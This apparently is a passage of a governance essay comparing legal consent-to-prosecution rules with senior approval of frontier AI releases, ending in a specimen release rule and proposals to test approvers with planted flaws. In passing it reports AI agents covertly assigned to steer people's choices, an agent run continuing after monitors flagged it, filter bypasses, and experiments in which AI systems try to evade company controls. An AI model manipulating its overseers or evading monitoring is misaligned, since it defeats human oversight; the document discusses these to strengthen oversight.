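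The CPS tells prosecutors to allow at least four weeks for a decision on consent when the suspect is on bail, but the Law Officers can decide urgent cases within hours. They usually receive 100 to 150 applications a year, or two or three a week. The change boards in the Financial Conduct Authority's review faced nearly 60 major changes a week, so the Law Officers can probably examine each case more closely, although they also have other ministerial work. The Attorney General's Office does not say in its guidance how many applications the Law Officers refuse.

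Consent covers the case the prosecutor described. If the charges later change so much that the original basis for consent no longer holds, the prosecutor must tell the Attorney General's Office. The prosecutor should also consult the Attorney General, where practicable, before dropping the case on public-interest grounds. An AI company could treat its approvals the same way, so that approval of a restricted trial would not cover a later public service with weaker filters.

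### Harm that a later power cannot prevent

The Law Commission's *Consents to Prosecution* (1998) is a detailed study of when the law should require consent to a prosecution. The Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, was mainly concerned with private prosecutions. Any citizen can generally start one without applying the two tests that bind the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS).

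The law already had ways to review a private prosecution after it began and stop a bad one. The Director could take over the case and end it, and the Attorney General could halt a case in the Crown Court. Professor Sir John Smith, a leading criminal lawyer, therefore asked why these powers were not enough.

The Commission answered that a prosecution can do harm before anyone stops it. In one of its examples, someone starts a private prosecution against a council leader shortly before an election. The newspapers report the charge and the leader loses votes. The CPS later takes over the case and drops it, but the election result stands. The Commission concluded that the law should require consent only where starting proceedings could do serious harm that stopping them later would not prevent. By the same reasoning, prior approval matters more for publishing a model's weights than for running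 a restricted trial.

The Commission found three categories of offence that should need consent:

- offences where a defendant is very likely to have a reasonable argument that the prosecution itself violates a right under the European Convention on Human Rights, such as free expression;
- offences that involve national security or have an international element, such as war crimes;
- offences where private prosecutors are likely to abuse their right to prosecute and the start of proceedings would do irreparable harm, as in the council leader's case.

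National security fits the Commission's general argument less well than the other two. The Commission included these offences mainly because it thought somebody accountable to Parliament should weigh the wider consequences of a trial. Mr Justice Longmore objected that the Attorney General could do this by stopping a case after it began. He preferred a decision made openly, with a public explanation, to one made "behind closed doors before it begins". The Commission accepted that his objection had merit, but worried about the distress and expense that private war-crimes prosecutions could cause before they were stopped.

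Longmore's objection also applies to AI releases. When a government orders a company to withdraw a public model, as the US government did with Fable 5, outsiders can see the withdrawal and ask why it happened. If an approver quietly refuses a release, outsiders may never learn that anyone proposed it.

### The reasons the Commission rejected

Officials had traditionally given other reasons for requiring consent, and the Commission rejected most of them. It agreed that prosecutions with weak evidence do harm, but could not identify particular offences that tend to lead to them. For the same reason, it rejected using consent to prevent prosecutions that are trivial or ignore mitigating circumstances. A theft can be trivial or very serious, and a rule requiring consent for every theft would cover both.

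Lawmakers have to decide in advance which offences need consent, but the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the conduct emerge only in each case. A company that required senior approval for "dangerous releases" would have a similar problem, because someone would have to judge the danger before knowing whether the rule applied. One solution is to send every case to the approver. The Crown Prosecution Service suggested this for private prosecutions, but admitted that it would be heavy-handed and would mean vetting many cases that posed no risk to the public interest.

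Another traditional reason for requiring consent was that some offences are so vaguely worded that a senior person should decide when to enforce them. The Commission thought Parliament should define offences clearly instead of relying on an approver to make up for poor drafting. It also considered vexatious prosecutions, which are brought from spite or another improper motive, and decided that a bad motive alone was no reason to block a case that had good evidence and was otherwise in the public interest.

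Doctors' representatives asked for special protection from private prosecutions for manslaughter, because a charge could ruin a doctor's career even if the case later collapsed. The Commission refused because lorry drivers accused of manslaughter and teachers accused of indecent assault could make the same argument, and because nobody had produced evidence that misconceived private prosecutions had substantially damaged doctors' working lives.

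The consultation also produced some rough evidence about offences that have no consent requirement. The Criminal Bar Association pointed out that the lack of one for conspiracy to defraud had caused no evident problem, even though the offence is broad and uncertain. The Commission likewise knew of no harm from the lack of one for threatening behaviour in public, although that offence restricts free expression. This suggests that many offences do not need a consent requirement. However, the evidence rests on lawyers' impressions, and nobody had counted bad prosecutions with and without the requirement.

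### A list that nobody planned

The Commission's main criticism was that the existing rules were haphazard. Lord Simon, a former Solicitor General, had called the list of offences "an absolute hotchpotch". For example, prosecutors needed the Director's consent to charge a man with stealing from his wife, but not to charge him with blackmailing or wounding her. In some bribery cases, they needed a Law Officer's consent for a charge under statute but not for one under the common law. Prosecutors could therefore sometimes avoid the consent requirement by choosing a different charge.

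Parliament had rarely discussed the principles behind these rules. According to the Commission, consent clauses usually came near the end of a bill, where Parliament did not examine them in detail. The current CPS list still includes offences involving sewers and agreements not to bid at auctions.

The Commission also worried about delay and the burden on senior officials, but found little evidence that either was serious. At the time, the Law Officers expected to decide most cases within five working days. The CPS now recommends that prosecutors allow four weeks when a suspect is on bail, although the average decision may be quicker.

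The risk of political bias was more controversial. The Attorney General belongs to the government but must make these decisions without regard to party politics. Lord Steyn, a senior judge, thought this arrangement depended on "Chinese walls in the mind of the Attorney-General". In the Commission's consultation, 24 people commented on who should have the power to consent, and six disagreed with the Commission's plan because they feared political bias.

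The Commission replied that nobody had given it a documented case of bias. This is limited evidence that there was none, because a biased refusal of consent leaves no trial to examine, and a court had recently held that it could not review a Law Officer's refusal.

There is also a good argument for involving a minister. The Franks Committee, which reviewed the law on official secrets in 1972, thought that only the Attorney General could consult other ministers directly about the national interest and answer to Parliament for the decision. A prosecutor might not know that a trial would disrupt talks with another country. Such information may be the most useful thing the Attorney General adds, because when the Law Officers review the evidence, they apply the same test as the prosecutor to a summary the prosecutor wrote, and could easily miss the same weaknesses.

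In a 1999 written answer in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the Solicitor General accepted the report's proposals in principle and promised legislation "when parliamentary time allows". The government wanted to apply the three categories flexibly and to keep the option of requiring consent for other reasons of public policy.

The Law Commission's *Consents to prosecution* project page lists the recommendations as accepted, but Parliament did not carry them all out. The CPS still lists the consent requirement in the Explosive Substances Act 1883, which the Commission recommended abolishing. It also lists a 1996 rule requiring consent to prosecute some killings in which the victim died more than three years after the injury. The Commission had proposed that rule because it expected a rise in difficult old cases, but decided it was unnecessary after a year in which nobody applied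 for consent. Some later law follows the Commission's approach. For example, bribery charges now need the Director's consent instead of a Law Officer's.

### Who may give the Director's consent

Under the Prosecution of Offences Act 1985, any Crown Prosecutor can usually give the Director's consent, so the requirement does not ensure that a very senior person examines each case. In *Walker* (2016), the Court of Appeal held that a prosecutor who decides there is enough evidence, chooses the offence and tells the police to charge has thereby given consent. The prosecutor does not have to record it separately.

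In these cases, the proposer and the approver can be the same person, so the requirement adds no second opinion within the CPS. It still restricts private prosecutors and other agencies, which must ask the CPS for consent. The Law Commission wanted the Director to be able to delegate consent only to the head of the CPS department that handles the most serious and sensitive cases. The current guidance shows that this limit was not adopted.

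Parliament made the rule much stricter for some offences. Under the Bribery Act 2010, the Director must consent personally. If the Director is unavailable, only someone the Director designated in writing can decide, and the CPS names its Director of Legal Services for this role. The Attorney General's power is also personal, and only the Solicitor General can exercise it instead.

Personal consent also requires a more thorough evidence file. The prosecutor must explain the evidence, the likely defences and the public-interest factors on both sides. The file must include any representations from the defence and any significant disclosable material that undermines the prosecution's case. A senior prosecutor checks it before it reaches the Director. A similar rule would have helped the officials who approved the Challenger launch, because nobody told them that the booster company's engineers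 had objected.

### A charge one day too early

If prosecutors start a case without the consent they need, the proceedings are invalid. In *Lalchan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that a conviction in such a case is unsafe, although it stands until a court quashes it. The police can still arrest a suspect, and a court can keep the suspect in custody, before anyone consents. Prosecutors can usually correct the mistake by getting consent and starting again with an identical charge.

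They could not do this in the case of Liam Óg Ó hAnnaidh, a member of the Irish rap group Kneecap. He allegedly displayed a flag supporting Hezbollah, which is banned in the UK, at a London concert on 21 November 2024. He denied the allegation. Only a magistrates' court can try this offence, and prosecutors have six months to bring a charge. The Director also needed the Attorney General's permission before consenting.

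Ó hAnnaidh was charged on 21 May 2025, six months to the day after the concert, according to Dawn's *Irish-language rapper wins court victory* (2026). Prosecutors asked for the Attorney General's permission and received it the next day, as reported in The Irish Times' *‘I’m a free mawn’* (2026), but the time limit had passed by then.

In *Rex v Liam Og O hAnnaidh* (2025), at Westminster Magistrates' Court, the defendant's lawyers argued that the charge had not received the necessary consent within the time limit, and that the police, not the Crown Prosecution Service, had decided to charge him. The chief magistrate, Paul Goldspring, threw out the case that September because the prosecution had begun unlawfully.

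The CPS lost its High Court appeal on 11 March in *The Director of Public Prosecutions v Liam Óg Ó hAnnaidh* (2026). Lord Justice Edis refused to stretch the statute's wording to save the charge, according to PILA's *English High Court Confirms Terrorism Charge Against Kneecap Member Cannot Proceed* (2026). He also stressed that the decision had nothing to do with whether Ó hAnnaidh committed the offence, according to Luck's *Kneecap rapper will not face trial after government loses appeal*. Ó hAnnaidh will not face trial, and the courts have neither convicted nor acquitted him.

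The dispute depended on when a prosecution begins. Under the CPS guidance, a prosecution for an offence that only magistrates can try begins when the defendant enters a plea. But the Law Gazette explains that where prosecutors use a written charge, issuing it starts the proceedings. In its summary of the judgment, the High Court (2026) said that permission and consent must both come before the written charge and within the six months. A rule for AI releases would need an equally exact starting point, since a company might otherwise argue that giving early customers access was only a test.

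A commentary in Prospect argues that administrative convenience should not override the time limit or the need for permission. This is more convincing than the view of the Law Gazette, which finds it concerning that the prosecution failed even though the Director and the Attorney General both thought the evidence sufficient and a trial in the public interest. Once prosecutors have announced a charge, refusing permission forces them to abandon it in public, which makes it harder for the Attorney General to decide independently. The strict rule also led the CPS to promise to update its procedures after it lost.

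### The wrong official

American law on wiretaps is similarly strict about who gives approval. Under Title III of a 1968 crime act, federal investigators need a judge's order to listen to a suspect's calls, and a senior Justice Department official must approve the application before they submit it. The original law allowed only the Attorney General, or an assistant attorney general he had specially designated, to give this approval.

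In 1970, federal agents wanted to tap the phone of Dominic Giordano, a suspected drug dealer. Attorney General John Mitchell was away, so his executive assistant approved the request and put Mitchell's initials on it. The papers sent to the judge named a different official, who had not reviewed the request either. The judge authorised the wiretap.

In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the executive assistant had no power to approve the application. Congress had wanted a senior, accountable official to decide whether each case justified such an intrusive method. Although a judge had later approved the wiretap, prosecutors could not use the evidence from it. In a companion case, *United States v. Chavez*, Mitchell had personally approved one of the wiretaps, but the papers named someone else as the approving official. The Court allowed that evidence because the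 right person had made the decision.

The two American cases distinguish a false approval from a clerical error, and a rule on AI releases should do the same. If an assistant approved a model in the chief executive's name, the company would have bypassed its approval requirement. If the chief executive approved it and somebody typed the wrong name on the form, the approval would still be valid. Congress has since expanded the list of senior officials who can approve wiretaps, which makes it easier to find an authorised person when the Attorney General is away.

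### Can a court review the Attorney General?

Someone who thinks the Director wrongly refused to prosecute can ask a court for judicial review, in which judges check whether the decision was lawful but do not remake it. They rarely intervene. By contrast, a court held in 1995 that it could not review the Solicitor General's refusal to consent to a prosecution for contempt of court by publishing material that could prejudice a trial. In *Campbell* (2025), the High Court held that some of the Attorney General's functions are immune from review on any ground.

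Holbrook's *Should Decisions of the Attorney General be Judicially Reviewable?* describes the debate that followed. *Campbell* concerned the Attorney General's power to allow an application to reopen an inquest, and the Supreme Court agreed in November 2025 to hear an appeal. That month, the Law Commission recommended that courts be able to review the Attorney General's decisions about contempt, including whether to grant or refuse consent. Holbrook works for the Commission, but she also sets out the opposing arguments.

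Supporters of review point out that courts can already review CPS decisions, and that the Attorney General, as a politician, has more reason to favour political allies. The academic John McGarry has pointed to cases in which Attorneys General did not bring contempt proceedings against senior government politicians over what they had published. People might suspect bias because of these cases, though they do not prove it. The possibility of review could discourage biased decisions even if courts rarely overturned any.

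The Attorney General's Office replied that immunity reflects the Law Officers' unique constitutional role, and that changing the rule for contempt could call their other decisions into question. The Commission thought Parliament could change the rule for contempt alone. Some opponents also feared a flood of frivolous claims, but the Commission thought this unlikely because courts would seldom allow a claim to proceed. Even if a claim succeeded, the court would not replace the Attorney General's decision with its own.

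The Commission has the better argument, because without review the main check on the Attorney General is Parliament, where the government usually has a majority. In an AI company, the board has a similar role, since it can reverse the chief executive's decisions. But a board may have as much to gain from a profitable launch as the chief executive, so it is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer.

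### The comparison feature by feature

| Feature | Consent to prosecution | Release approval in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who the gate protects | Mainly the possible defendant, and sometimes national interests | Mainly outsiders whom criminals could harm with the model |
| Cost of a wrongful refusal | A victim sees no trial, and an offender may go free | Defenders and other users go without a useful tool |
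| Test | Two established tests, mostly about past events | The company's own thresholds and a forecast of misuse |
| Approver's independence | Public officials with no financial stake, though one is a politician | Often a chief executive who gains from the launch |
| Delegation | From almost none to any Crown Prosecutor | At OpenAI, to a person the chief executive designates |
| Effect of bypassing the gate | The proceedings are invalid | Users keep what they have obtained |
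| Later checks | A trial and a possible appeal | Monitoring and withdrawal, but almost none for published weights |

In a prosecution, the consent requirement protects the defendant, who is also best placed to enforce it. Ó hAnnaidh knew about the charge against him, and his lawyers had good reason to check for a missing permission. A hospital that criminals might attack with a new AI model does not know that the company is considering releasing the model, and cannot check whether the right person approved it. A consent requirement for release therefore depends much more on insiders and regulators to notice when a company bypasses it.

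Wrongful refusals also have more visible victims in criminal law than in model release. A crime victim usually knows that nobody has been prosecuted and can complain or, if the CPS made the decision, ask a court to review it, while few defenders know which models an approver has refused to release.

The rule on conflicts of interest is harder to apply to AI releases. The two Law Officers can take over each other's cases because a conflict usually affects only one of them. A chief executive who gains from every launch always has a conflict, and so does a designee whose pay depends on the company's success. Handing the decision to someone else would help only if that person had no stake in the company's success.

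Invalidating a prosecution brought without consent works as a penalty because the prosecutor still needs a court to hear the case. If the court refuses, the prosecution ends. Similarly, investigators with an improperly approved wiretap need a court to admit the evidence. A company that has published a model's weights needs nothing more from anyone, so the law would have to penalise the company rather than invalidate the release.

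The analogy is weakest on what happens after approval. Consent to prosecution only allows a case to begin. The defence can then challenge the evidence, and the court can convict only if it is sure of guilt, a much higher standard than the prosecutor's. A prosecutor can therefore properly bring a case with a 55% chance of conviction, even though nearly half of such cases would end in acquittal. An approver who released a model with a 45% chance of causing serious harm would be reckless unless someone could stop the harm later, and there is no check equivalent to a court once a model's weights are published.

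A prosecutor mostly judges whether the evidence proves something that has already happened, and can draw on many earlier verdicts. A release approver has to forecast what strangers will do with a new capability, with few earlier cases to learn from. Prosecutors also have to make some predictions, such as how a trial would affect a victim's health or relations with another country. Even on the evidential test, prosecutors in a 1997 study cited by the Law Commission acknowledged that they might reach different conclusions about the same finely balanced case. Release approvers are likely to disagree more often, because they have neither an established test nor a steady supply of verdicts from which to learn of their mistakes.

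## Which releases warrant senior approval and what the rule should say

A company that sent every release to one senior person would soon have the problem of the banks' change boards, with about two minutes for each decision. Five questions can pick out the releases that deserve her time:

1. Could the release cause severe harm?
2. Would the release, or the harm it does, be hard to reverse?
3. Would the harm fall mainly on outsiders?
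4. Does the decision need judgement that a fixed test cannot supply?
5. Are such decisions few enough for a senior person to examine properly?

The question about severity comes from the break-even calculation, since a gate that blocks some good releases is worthwhile only if the bad ones would do much more damage. The question about reversibility is close to the Law Commission's test for consent to prosecution, which is whether stopping the prosecution later would still prevent the harm. The question about outsiders is needed because a product team has good reason to avoid an outage that would annoy its own customers, but less reason to protect a hospital that isn't a customer.

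If the answer to any of these three questions is no, the company usually doesn't need a gate. If the possible harm is small, or falls on the company itself, peer review within the team should be enough. If the harm could be severe but the company could stop it in time, review after release is better.

If the answer to all three is yes, somebody outside the team should have to agree first, but it need not be a senior person. When a test measures the danger directly, an automatic rule is better, such as "do not launch if testers get a working exploit past the filters within 40 hours". The pass mark needs a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the margin should cover later gains in capability, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and users who get round the safeguards. When decisions need judgement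 but are too numerous for a senior person to make individually, that person should approve a policy for the whole class, let trained staff apply it, and review a sample of their decisions.

### Six releases sorted

| Release | Severe harm? | Hard to reverse? | Harms outsiders? | Needs judgement? | Few enough? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights of a model above a cyber threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Senior approval |
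| The same model as a safeguarded public service | If safeguards fail | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Senior approval of the launch (contestable) |
| Safeguards removed for vetted defenders | If a user leaks or misuses the output | Partly | Yes | Yes | Programmes, but not users | Senior approval of the programme (contestable) |
| A minor update | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Peer review and automated tests |
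| A paper describing a dangerous method | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | After screening | Approval by a specialist committee (contestable) |
| Wide internal use | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Deployments, but not actions | Senior approval of the deployment (contestable) |

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case for requiring senior approval. Approving the release might still be right, for example if attackers can already download an equally capable model, but somebody has to check that the other model is as capable, because the company cannot correct a mistake once the weights are public.

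The argument for requiring senior approval before the public service launches is that an exploit obtained in the first week keeps working even after the company closes the service. Major launches are also rare enough to examine. A critic could reasonably prefer to launch first and have a security team watch, since the company can tighten the filters or withdraw the service within hours. The case for prior approval weakens if independent tests show that existing models already give attackers the same help, as Anthropic said of the bypass that led to the suspension of Fable 5.

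Whether a release to vetted defenders needs senior approval depends on how many there are. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking a dangerous exploit, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5% with ten organisations and about 78% with 300. A small trial probably does not need senior approval, and refusing it could easily do more harm than allowing it. A large programme does need senior approval, but trained staff can admit each user on the approver's terms.

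For a minor update, the difficulty is deciding what counts as minor, which depends on how the company words the trigger.

Research papers need a different approver. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication without the dangerous details, access for vetted researchers, and delayed release. A committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would decide whether to withhold anything. It would have to record who could misuse the work, how likely and how serious the misuse would be, what could reduce the danger, which level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider the decision.

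However, Navaie's committee approves restrictions, not publication. An incomplete form counts against withholding the material, so a dangerous paper that nobody flags would be published in full. This default protects open science and makes it harder for a company to hide embarrassing results by citing safety. But when a paper contains the working steps of an attack, it seems safer to leave them out until the committee agrees to include them. This is contestable, because other researchers may soon find the method anyway, and the vote on the H5N1 papers showed how far experts can disagree about the same manuscript.

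Companies use AI agents internally on too large a scale for senior staff to approve each action. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. It estimates from the companies' partial disclosures that people at Anthropic and OpenAI review less than 0.01% of what such agents do. A senior approver can still decide whether a new model may run outside a sealed test environment, which tools it gets and who monitors it. The objection is that companies learn what a model can do partly by using it, so the evidence an approver needs may not exist yet. Letting a few testers use the model in a sealed environment first, without senior approval, would supply some of that evidence.

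### A specimen rule

The rule below is for a company whose safety framework already sets a cyber threshold. Its numbers are only illustrative.

1. *Trigger.* Nobody may give new people access to a capability above the threshold until the approver agrees in writing. This covers published weights, outside services, loosened safeguards, added tools, internal use beyond the testing team, and papers that explain how to reproduce the capability. Staff must compare each change with the last version the approver examined, and submit it if any safety measure has worsened by more than 10%.
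2. *Approver.* A person whom the company names publicly decides, or a named deputy if she is away or has a conflict of interest. A committee that includes an outside expert decides on papers. The chief executive may stop a release that the approver has allowed. Only the board may overrule a refusal.
3. *Independence.* The approver and deputy may not report to anyone responsible for sales, or receive pay that depends on a launch or on the share price. Only the board may remove them, and it must give written reasons.
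4. *Evidence file.* The proposer must submit the full test results, the safeguards, a comparison with what attackers can already get, and a more restricted alternative. Anyone who worked on the tests may add an objection in their own words. The file must keep objections that people later withdraw. The approver must commission at least one test herself.
5. *Refusal.* The approver must refuse if the file is incomplete, if the model misses a pass mark that the company set before testing, or if she is not persuaded that the benefits outweigh the expected harm to outsiders. A low risk of one kind cannot offset an unacceptable risk of another.
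6. *Conditions.* The approver may limit the users, features or duration. She must state what new evidence would end the approval.
7. *Expiry.* Approval lapses after six months, or as soon as such evidence appears. Permission to publish weights or a paper lapses after 30 days if the company has not used it.
8. *Time limits and urgent cases.* The approver must decide within ten working days of receiving a complete file. If she is late, the board must find out why, but the release still waits. If defenders are facing an attack, she may decide within 24 hours on a shorter file, and that approval lasts 14 days. The urgent route never covers weights or papers.
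9. *Delegation.* The head of security, who must also satisfy clause 3, may approve trials with up to ten vetted organisations and admit users to an approved programme. The approver may delegate nothing else, and no AI system may decide.
10. *Record.* Before the release, the approver must record her decision, her reasons, her answer to each objection and the hours she spent. The company must publish a summary within 30 days and report the number of refusals each year.
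11. *Bypass.* If anyone releases a capability without approval, the company must withdraw it where possible, tell the board within a day and tell the regulator within three. Deliberate bypass is grounds for dismissal at any rank. A clerical error does not cancel a genuine approval.

The trigger should compare each new version with the last one the approver examined, because teams could otherwise split a release into steps too small to need approval. Suppose the approver examined a filter that blocks 1,000 dangerous test requests, and each of ten later updates reduces the number blocked by 5%. If staff compared each version with the one before it, no update would reach the 10% limit, even though the tenth version blocks only about 600 requests. The third update would exceed the limit when compared with the version the approver examined, because it blocks only 857. A team could still spread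 its changes across many measures and keep each just below the limit, which is one reason to make every approval expire.

The trigger also mentions tools because a company can increase a capability without changing the model. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) cites research showing that more computing time and better surrounding software make models more capable. Wang also argues that developers should control the release of dangerous capabilities, while the organisation using a model should have the final say over each business action. He is promoting his own governance framework, but the division is sensible. For example, once the approver has allowed a bank to have the model, the bank decides which payments the model may make.

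The independence clause would rule out almost any chief executive as the approver, so companies will resist it. The business keeps control over its products if the chief executive can stop releases but not force them through. The board can still overrule a refusal, because one person's mistake should not permanently block a good release.

The Challenger launch decision went wrong at the evidence stage, so the rule keeps dissent in the evidence file even if the dissenter later gives in. Asking for a more restricted alternative means the approver doesn't have to choose between full release and no release. Running her own test makes her less dependent on the proposer's test.

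The ban on offsetting risks needs some defence, because other industries sometimes allow offsetting. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle that lets a company accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. They find that AI safety frameworks usually do not explain how to combine different risks. Offsetting makes little sense when different people bear the risks. For example, a model's excellent biological safeguards do not help a hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack.

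Conditions and expiry dates make it easier to approve a limited release now and reconsider it later. Neither helps once the company has published a model's weights, so the 30-day limit applies only to unused permission. The limit prevents a team from relying on a file that new attacks have made obsolete. Urgent approvals expire quickly because people misuse urgent labels, as happened with British requests for communications data.

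The limits on delegation follow *Giordano*, in which an assistant approved a wiretap in the Attorney General's name. They rule out delegating approval to an AI system, but an AI system can still steer the person who signs. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The approver should therefore read the main test results herself before reading any AI-written summary.

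The record helps others check for rubber-stamping. Under the European code, developers are already expected to give their reasons for deploying a model, so part of this work is not new. The last clause penalises people because a release can't be undone once the model has been downloaded. Under its own rule, a company can do no more than dismiss them, and fines would need a contract or a statute.

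### Current proposals and their weaknesses

Several clauses resemble proposals researchers published in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named owner for every consequential decision, including the release itself and earlier choices such as which evaluations to run. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will never hand to AI agents and report any case in which an agent made one anyway.

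Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that naming people has risks. People with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend. One name can also distract from the failure of a whole organisation. If the named person can't face any consequences, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "the name is decoration". The specimen rule tries to reduce the second problem by recording everyone's objections, but hurried readers will still look for the signature.

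Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving an outside supervisor the full record and publishing a summary of who decided, whether anyone challenged the decision and what happened afterwards. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely. In Navaie's proposal, committee members would sign a public log of what they had withheld, and anyone could appeal to a second committee in which at least half the members were new.

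The main objection to publishing records is security, since a record of why a model is dangerous may help an attacker. The two-version arrangement addresses most of this concern but requires trusting the supervisor. Another objection is cost. Large developers can easily afford the staff to keep such records, but small ones may struggle, so the duty should depend on a model's capability. Companies could also write fluent summaries with no substance. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this and ask for details that others can check, such as names, dates and numbers.

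They also want every company to have used its power to stop a system, to have tested that power in front of an independent observer, or to admit that it has done neither. Pistillo and colleagues report that, in a case OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A drill could have revealed that delay before a real incident did.

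However, a drill shows only that the switch works, not that anyone would use it against a profitable product while a competitor was catching up. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They propose giving the power to stop to an outsider, paid from a fund to which all the developers contribute. A developer facing an expensive stop could still leave the arrangement or move the work abroad, as they acknowledge, so the power would eventually need a basis in law.

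No trial has tested any of these proposals. Rosenbacke and colleagues rely on analogies with fifty older institutions, from referees to quarantine, which they describe as "principles, not proof". Three of the four researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions, and could benefit if companies adopted their ideas.

### Planting flaws to test the approver

A company can test whether its approver notices problems by giving her files with deliberate mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows. They propose reporting how often people at AI companies reject flawed proposals from AI agents. Their employer, Apollo Research, has tested the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way, but they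 know of no published test of the human reviewers who act on what those monitors flag.

Five planted files can be enough to identify a very weak approver. An approver who catches 70% of serious flaws, each independently, would miss all five in only 0.24% of trials (0.3⁵). One who catches 10% would miss all five in 59% of trials (0.9⁵), about 240 times as often. Five files are much less useful for telling a good approver from a mediocre one. An approver who catches 70% of flaws would find at least three of the five about 84% of the time, and one who catches half would do so 50% of the time.

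Tests of scientific peer review suggest that companies should not expect high scores. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, so the figures could understate how many bad papers they would have kept out.

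The test also needs files that deserve approval, since an approver who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a useful model, although it tested checks on AI-written code instead of senior people. The developers planted 65 defects and added 69 changes without planted defects. The checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects. The developers also had a language model check whether each refusal gave the right reason, and 44 of 46 did for one reviewer. Most objections to the changes without planted defects pointed to real weaknesses, so a company should read such objections before it counts them as wrongful refusals.

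The planted flaws must also be real and serious. For *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models notice flaws in experiment designs, human reviewers compared the original design with the altered one and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. An outside expert could do the same for each planted file. Someone who knows about the test must also be able to intercept any approval before it leads to a real release.

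A good test score can still be misleading. Approvers may read more carefully when they suspect a test, and a company with ten real releases a year can hardly add five fictitious ones without approvers noticing. Tests made by altering early drafts of real files would be harder to spot. Flaws are also easier to find when they are common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people miss more targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, partly because they look at fewer objects. An approver who catches 70% of flaws in a test where half the files are bad may therefore catch a smaller share in ordinary work. This effect is also a reason to keep planting flaws. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that airports use fictitious weapons partly to make threats less rare and to give screeners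 feedback that real work seldom provides.

Tests with planted files lack the pressure of a real launch, which may lead an approver to let through a flaw they have noticed. The files also contain only flaws that the testers thought of, so a danger that nobody at the company understands will be missing from both the test and the real files. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly notes that experiments in which AI systems try to evade a company's controls measure what oversight could catch more than what it does catch in real work. A company should therefore treat a bad score as a reason to change the approver or the process, and a good score as only modest reassurance.

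### Delay, expertise and blame

The strongest objection to requiring senior approval is that attackers do not wait for it. The specimen rule lets small trials with vetted defenders start without that approval, so the people who need the model most urgently can often use it while the senior approver examines the public launch. The remaining delay will sometimes leave a system open to an attack that the model could have prevented. This seems worth accepting for published weights, but it may not be for a public service whose capabilities attackers already have. In that case, the company should raise its approval threshold to exempt such services.

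Seniority is also a poor substitute for expertise. An executive may sign a file that she does not understand, especially if an AI system wrote most of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers should have to demonstrate their understanding. They would explain the safety argument, reason from it, challenge it, revise it when the evidence changed, and predict what would happen in new circumstances. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers applied the method to a fictional robotics company and devised tests, but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

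The approver needs to be senior enough to refuse the head of product without being fired, but seniority beyond that adds little. A company should therefore choose the most expert person who has that protection, or could get it from the board, rather than the most senior person available.

Blame is harder to deal with, because a harmful release makes the news and a wrongful refusal usually doesn't. An approver who cares about her reputation will refuse too much. The board can help by judging her reasoning instead of the outcome, but only if it examines refusals as closely as approvals. The rule makes her give reasons for both, and the board could have an outsider review a sample of each. If another developer releases a similar capability and a year passes with no reported serious misuse, the refusal was probably too cautious, although harm may have gone unnoticed.
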